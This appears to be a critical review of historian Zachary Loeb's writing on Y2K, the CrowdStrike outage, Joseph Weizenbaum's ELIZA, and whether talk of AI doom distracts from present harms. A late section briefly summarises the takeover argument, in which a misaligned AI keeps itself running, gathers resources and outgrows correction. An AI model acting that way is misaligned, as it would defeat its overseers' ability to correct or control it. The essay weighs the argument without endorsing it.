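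Archives can tell a historian what programmers feared, what they found when they tested their systems and what they changed, but not what would have happened without those changes. John Koskinen, who led the President's Council, testified in early 2000 that everyone he knew who had worked on Y2K believed they had avoided a major risk of systemic failure. His testimony is good evidence of what those people believed, and they knew the systems better than anyone, but they also had the most reason to think their work had mattered.

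Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, provides something closer to a comparison. By mid-February 2000 its contractors had received at least 50,475 claims for treatment dated 1900 or 2099. Officials traced most of them to doctors and other providers who had not upgraded their computers. Unrepaired systems therefore did fail for the predicted reason, and contractors sent back the claims. This supports both the warnings about the fault and Quiggin's view of how much harm it usually did. It is weak evidence of what would have happened if Medicare's own computers had gone unrepaired too.

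Loeb and Quiggin disagree less than it seems. Loeb accepts that nobody can say every cent was well spent. In a blog post twenty-five years after the event, Quiggin accepted that the repairs were important and successful for programmers with critical, date-dependent systems. He objected to the effort that went into checking fax machines and microwave ovens. A reader who had written software for medical laboratories replied that his team had found faults that would have affected a company testing samples from millions of patients. Loeb's account is convincing for systems like that one, but Quiggin's is better for a corner shop.

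### The CrowdStrike outage

A faulty CrowdStrike update on 19 July 2024 crashed computers running Microsoft Windows. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than one percent of all Windows machines. Because so many belonged to large organisations, airlines grounded flights, people struggled to reach their bank accounts, and some essential services stopped working properly.

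Five days later, in the TIME essay *Y2K Sent A Warning*, Loeb (2024) argued that the public had failed to learn from Y2K. In his view, people remembered it as a joke when they should have remembered that computers are fragile and that daily life depends on them. In early 2000, Representative Constance Morella had asked whether Y2K would lead to better long-term planning or merely prolong the short-sighted thinking behind it. Loeb answered that derision had kept Y2K from inspiring the effort she hoped for.

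The CrowdStrike outage is strong evidence that the dependence Loeb describes is real and that one mundane mistake can do damage in many places at once, but it is weaker evidence about what people learned from Y2K. Loeb does not show that anyone at CrowdStrike or the airlines was careless because they thought Y2K was a hoax. A society that had learned a great deal from Y2K could still have one such outage in twenty-four years. The causes also differed, since programmers had decades to find the two-digit year problem, while the faulty update arrived without warning.

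The CrowdStrike outage exposes a weakness in fix on failure. Quiggin expected Y2K errors to be spread over months, so people could fix them one at a time. The CrowdStrike update broke millions of machines within hours, and technicians had to restart many of them by hand. In the TIME essay, Loeb quotes Kevin Schick of the Gartner Group, who told Congress at the 1996 hearing that fixing something after it breaks costs far more than preventing the fault. Schick's advice suits a fault that strikes everywhere on the same day, which is how most people in 1999 imagined Y2K.

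## Commentary on today's AI: Weizenbaum, chatbots, hype and predictions of doom

When Loeb writes about AI, he often turns to Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had fled Nazi Germany in his youth. A program Weizenbaum built turned him into a critic of computing, though it did what he had built it to do, whereas Y2K and the CrowdStrike outage were cases of computers going wrong.

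### ELIZA

In the mid-1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect* explains that the program looked for a keyword in what the user typed and reflected it back as a simple phrase or question. When it found no keyword, it used stock lines such as "please go on". Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* opens with an exchange in which one side says that men are all alike and the other replies, "In what way?" The reply sounds attentive, but it would suit almost any sentence containing the word "alike", so the program could produce it without knowing what men are.

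The most famous version imitated the kind of psychotherapist who turns patients' statements into questions. Weizenbaum meant it as a parody. He didn't object to fooling people for a while, since he had already written a program that played five-in-a-row and published an article on how to make a computer appear intelligent. But he expected people to catch on. *From Joseph Weizenbaum to ChatGPT* quotes his 1966 view that once people looked at a program's inner workings, its "magic crumbles away".

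Many users told ELIZA their secrets, and some people thought the program could become the basis for a computer that understood language in general. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that it understood nothing she typed, yet when he walked in on her using it, she reacted as if he had interrupted a private conversation. He told that story for years, but he had a case to make, and one anecdote is weak evidence about people in general. If her reaction was typical, though, a notice that they are talking to a machine will not stop many users from confiding in it.

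Weizenbaum was also disturbed that psychiatrists took the parody seriously. He wrote in 1977 that ELIZA's only power was to deceive, and that nobody should build a humane therapy on that. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) applied the point to computing as a whole. His colleagues tended to ask whether a computer could do a job, but he wanted them to ask first whether it should, and to have the courage to say no.

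### Weizenbaum's letters to Mumford

In a journal article, Loeb used the letters Weizenbaum sent to Lewis Mumford from the early 1970s to the 1980s to show how much he learned from other critics, though people who write about him often cast him as a lone prophet. Mumford read the whole manuscript of *Computer Power and Human Reason* and convinced Weizenbaum that humanists' age-old complaints would carry more weight coming from a scientist. Weizenbaum also drew on Hannah Arendt, Jacques Ellul and others, and several of the critics he had learned from later cited him. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, accused Weizenbaum of picking up his writing style from Mumford and was puzzled to see him look so pleased.

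The same letters show how isolated Weizenbaum felt. Colleagues thanked him for the book in private but would not do so in public. At a conference in 1976 he listened to the historian Melvin Kranzberg rail against the enemies of technology, Mumford above all. A collection on computing reprinted one of his essays with two rebuttals after it, which it did for no other contributor. In 1978 he told Mumford that the world seemed to be getting exponentially worse, while his own efforts to help could increase only linearly.

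Only Weizenbaum's half of the correspondence survives, but it is good evidence of where his ideas came from. It is not evidence that the ideas were right. These critics read and encouraged one another, so their agreement counts for less than if they had reached the same conclusion separately. Loeb's article refutes the theory that Weizenbaum was merely upset about ELIZA by showing that he was already telling computer professionals at a 1965 symposium to learn to say "I will not do this".

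Loeb brought Weizenbaum to a wider audience in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, with the blog essay "Computers enable fantasies". Its ending, which (Roughly) Daily reprinted, includes five questions that Weizenbaum asked in 1978. He asked who benefits from technical progress and who its victims are, what limits people should put on the use of computers, and how computers affect human dignity and self-image. He also asked what irreversible forces the worship of technology sets in motion, and whether children will be able to live with the result.

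All of these questions apply to chatbots with little change. Loeb adds that people "almost never asked" such questions in 1978 and still almost never do. That is hard to reconcile with his own article, where a circle of critics was asking them in the 1970s and many scholars have taken them up since. It would be more accurate to say that the people who build and sell the machines seldom let the answers stop them. Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, had made fun of the standard essay on his subject, a kind still easy to find, which praised everything computers had done and then mentioned a few problems.

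### Which arguments need a limited machine

Some of the older critics' arguments rest on what computers cannot do. Mumford doubted that computers could invent new programs. Weizenbaum thought his colleagues overestimated AI. Writing before ChatGPT, Loeb agreed in his article on the letters that hype still overstated what AI systems could do.

Recent mathematical results undermine such doubts and make it harder to dismiss today's chatbots as larger ELIZAs. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, described AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic released one proof and OpenAI another, each with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem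 in topology, as GeekRadar (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. A program that only matched keywords and sounded sympathetic could not produce a proof that passes Lean's checks. *From Joseph Weizenbaum to ChatGPT* had already noted a vast technological gap between ELIZA and modern language models.

Weizenbaum's best-known rule also depends on a limit of computers. He wrote that because nobody knew how to make computers wise, people ought not to give them "tasks that demand wisdom". The rule would lapse if somebody built a wise computer. He doubted that anyone could, and the new proofs do not refute him, since a brilliant mathematician can be a terrible judge. But it is hard to say what a computer would have to do to count as wise, so evidence is unlikely to settle whether he was right.

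Weizenbaum's complaint that ELIZA deceived people has somewhat less force against a program that can follow what a patient says and answer sensibly, but it still applies fully to one that falsely persuades a patient that it cares about her.

The question of who gains and who loses from AI doesn't depend on any limit to what machines can do. A translator who loses her job to AI is no better off if its translations are good. Weizenbaum's point about responsibility doesn't depend on such a limit either. He called the belief in technological inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because engineers who hold it need not answer for what they build. Both arguments get stronger as machines improve, since a more capable machine gives its owner more power and displaces more people. Of Weizenbaum's arguments, these are the ones Loeb can use most safely in 2026.

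Weizenbaum appealed to the consciences of computer scientists rather than to the people who might use their work. But when an engineer refuses to build something, those people may be the ones who lose out. A patient who can't afford a therapist, for example, might prefer a chatbot to nothing.

### Standards and infrastructure

Loeb's May 2026 essay "New Initials, Old Issues" starts from three predictions of disaster: AI wipes out humanity, AI makes possible a surveillance state that nobody can escape, or layoffs and machine-made content drain life of meaning. Loeb finds it understandable that these scenarios dominate discussion, because executives and financiers bring them up so often. He then asks whether attention to "such obvious existential risks" might distract people from dangers that look banal. In the usual sense of the term, extinction is an existential risk and a permanent surveillance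 state could be one, but a general loss of meaning probably is not.

Loeb is concerned with dull dangers. He asks which standards people are now adopting to save money will cause trouble in thirty years, as the two-digit year did. He also points out that banks, telecommunications companies and the oil and gas industries are building AI into their operations. People who refuse to use AI may therefore depend on it anyway, much as people without a computer still depended on computers in 1999. Loeb quotes Bemer's 1974 line that "we are at the mercy of a system that must be fully operational." This dependence makes the kind of refusal Loeb admires in the Luddites harder, because a person can decline to use a chatbot but has little say over whether their bank uses AI.

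The essay's argument about infrastructure is stronger than its argument about standards. The infrastructure argument doesn't depend on predicting how capable AI will become, and the CrowdStrike outage has shown how much damage one fault in widely shared software can do. In the argument about standards, Loeb doesn't name any AI standard that worries him. That may be too much to ask, given how few people worried about two-digit years in 1968, but without an example, readers who agree with him don't know where to start looking.

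Loeb writes that Y2K cannot reveal whether AI will end the world, but it can help people think about how AI may be changing the world they know. He cites "Apocalypse When", his December 2025 essay for Empty Set, to support the similar point that a serious look at Y2K lets people ask what risks a society surrounds itself with once it embraces computers.

### Whether talk of doom serves the industry

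Loeb claims that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. He puts this as a question, although he later advises readers to look at AI's everyday uses "instead of focusing on End of Days scenarios". Critics of doom narratives often combine this claim with two others, that such talk is false and that it serves the AI industry. Loeb makes neither of those claims. He notices how often executives discuss disaster, but he does not say that they profit from it.

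Others argue that talk of AI doom serves the industry. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* calls AI executives' early warnings as much a sales tactic as an earnest prediction, since they told Congress how frightening AI was while trying to sell it to the government. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which argued that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race and investors to spend, and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation.

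Swoboda and colleagues found little support for this. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. They also note that tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the dangers of their products. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because an AI company that warns its product might outwit humanity is also advertising the product's intelligence, while a tobacco company gains nothing by announcing that cigarettes kill. It is also relevant that Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

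The industry's own behaviour is better evidence, but it is mixed. Gizmodo reports that the executives now want everyone to calm down. After at least one attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the company's policy chief questioned whether some of the talk was responsible. Nick Clegg made the distraction argument as Meta's president of global affairs, saying that current problems deserved full attention and expressing scepticism about futuristic speculation. If an argument were suspect whenever it suited a technology company, Loeb's question would be suspect too.

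Many of the people who give the warnings have no product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 largely so that he could criticise it freely. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026). In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to quit the leading companies, which is hard to see as marketing. Christiano and Bengio spoke after Loeb's essay came out, but Hinton had resigned three years before it. An account of doom talk that mentions only executives and financiers leaves out the people who are hardest to dismiss.

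### Whether it distracts from present harms

The claim about distraction is the easiest of the three to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did so in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

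The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as the more likely danger whatever they had read. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm rose slightly. In the second, participants who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. They found no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

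This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and that worrying about extinction uses it up. But reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for three years, and the public does not set the agenda of a parliament or a foundation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same reservation about institutions, funding and regulators.

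Swoboda and colleagues looked at some of those institutions. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit did concentrate on existential risk, which they consider natural for an international meeting. They accept that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data, for instance, may not help prevent an AI takeover. Their evidence is limited to a few examples from two countries, but the other side has offered less.

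Neither the experiments nor the legislation quite addresses Loeb's version of the claim. Hoes and Gilardi asked about harms that people already feared, such as bias, misinformation and unemployment. Loeb is worried about dangers that hardly anyone has noticed, and a survey can't detect a drop in concern that didn't exist. His claim remains a reasonable but open question until someone finds out whether engineers and regulators who spend more time on extinction spend less time checking the AI in a power grid.

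It is also unclear how much attention doom talk holds. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. If so, campaigners who talk about extinction may be hurting their own cause more than anyone else's.

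### Whether it is false

The usual argument that AI could cause human extinction, as Swoboda and colleagues present it, starts from the difficulty of telling a machine exactly what people want. A machine with slightly wrong goals would still have reason to keep itself running and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal. If it could also improve its own intelligence, it might soon be too capable for anyone to correct. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) disputes each step, from the intelligence explosion to the lethal outcome. That is the right way to challenge the argument, although any judgement from November 2025 about the pace of AI needs checking against the year that followed.

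Loeb does not attempt this, and history would be little help if he did. An essay on the Social Science Research Council's platform, where "New Initials, Old Issues" also appeared, goes much further. It compares warnings about AI with religious prophecies of the end and concludes that they matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties. But a prediction can resemble a religious prophecy and still be correct. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which puts just as much emphasis on the number of failed technological apocalypses, grants that each prediction has its own reasoning and deserves its own evaluation. Historians will also only ever find failed predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

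### Where the comparison with Y2K breaks down

Y2K had a known cause, date and repair. A programmer could test a computer by setting its clock forward to 2000. Nobody can test an AI system that does not exist yet, and researchers disagree about what would make one dangerous, when it might arrive and how to fix it. Testing made the Y2K forecasts less alarming in 1999, but leading AI researchers still disagree so much that, as Swoboda and colleagues observe, at least one camp must be fundamentally wrong. Quiggin's "fix on failure" approach would not work if the failure were human extinction.

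The Y2K comparison works much better for the dangers Loeb wants to discuss. A bank or a hospital could usefully start listing where it relies on AI, as organisations once had to list their computers.

People who fear extinction from AI, whom Loeb would like to hear less from, could also use his history to support their case. Twenty-five years passed between Bemer's first warning and the first hearing in Congress. They could compare Bengio to Bemer and argue against waiting that long again. Loeb could reply that anyone could check Bemer's warning with simple subtraction. But the critics he most admires had no such proof either, and they often sounded apocalyptic. Kranzberg called Mumford a prophet of doom, and Weizenbaum predicted in 1965 that computer scientists would one day publish their own doomsday clock, with its hands at five minutes to twelve.
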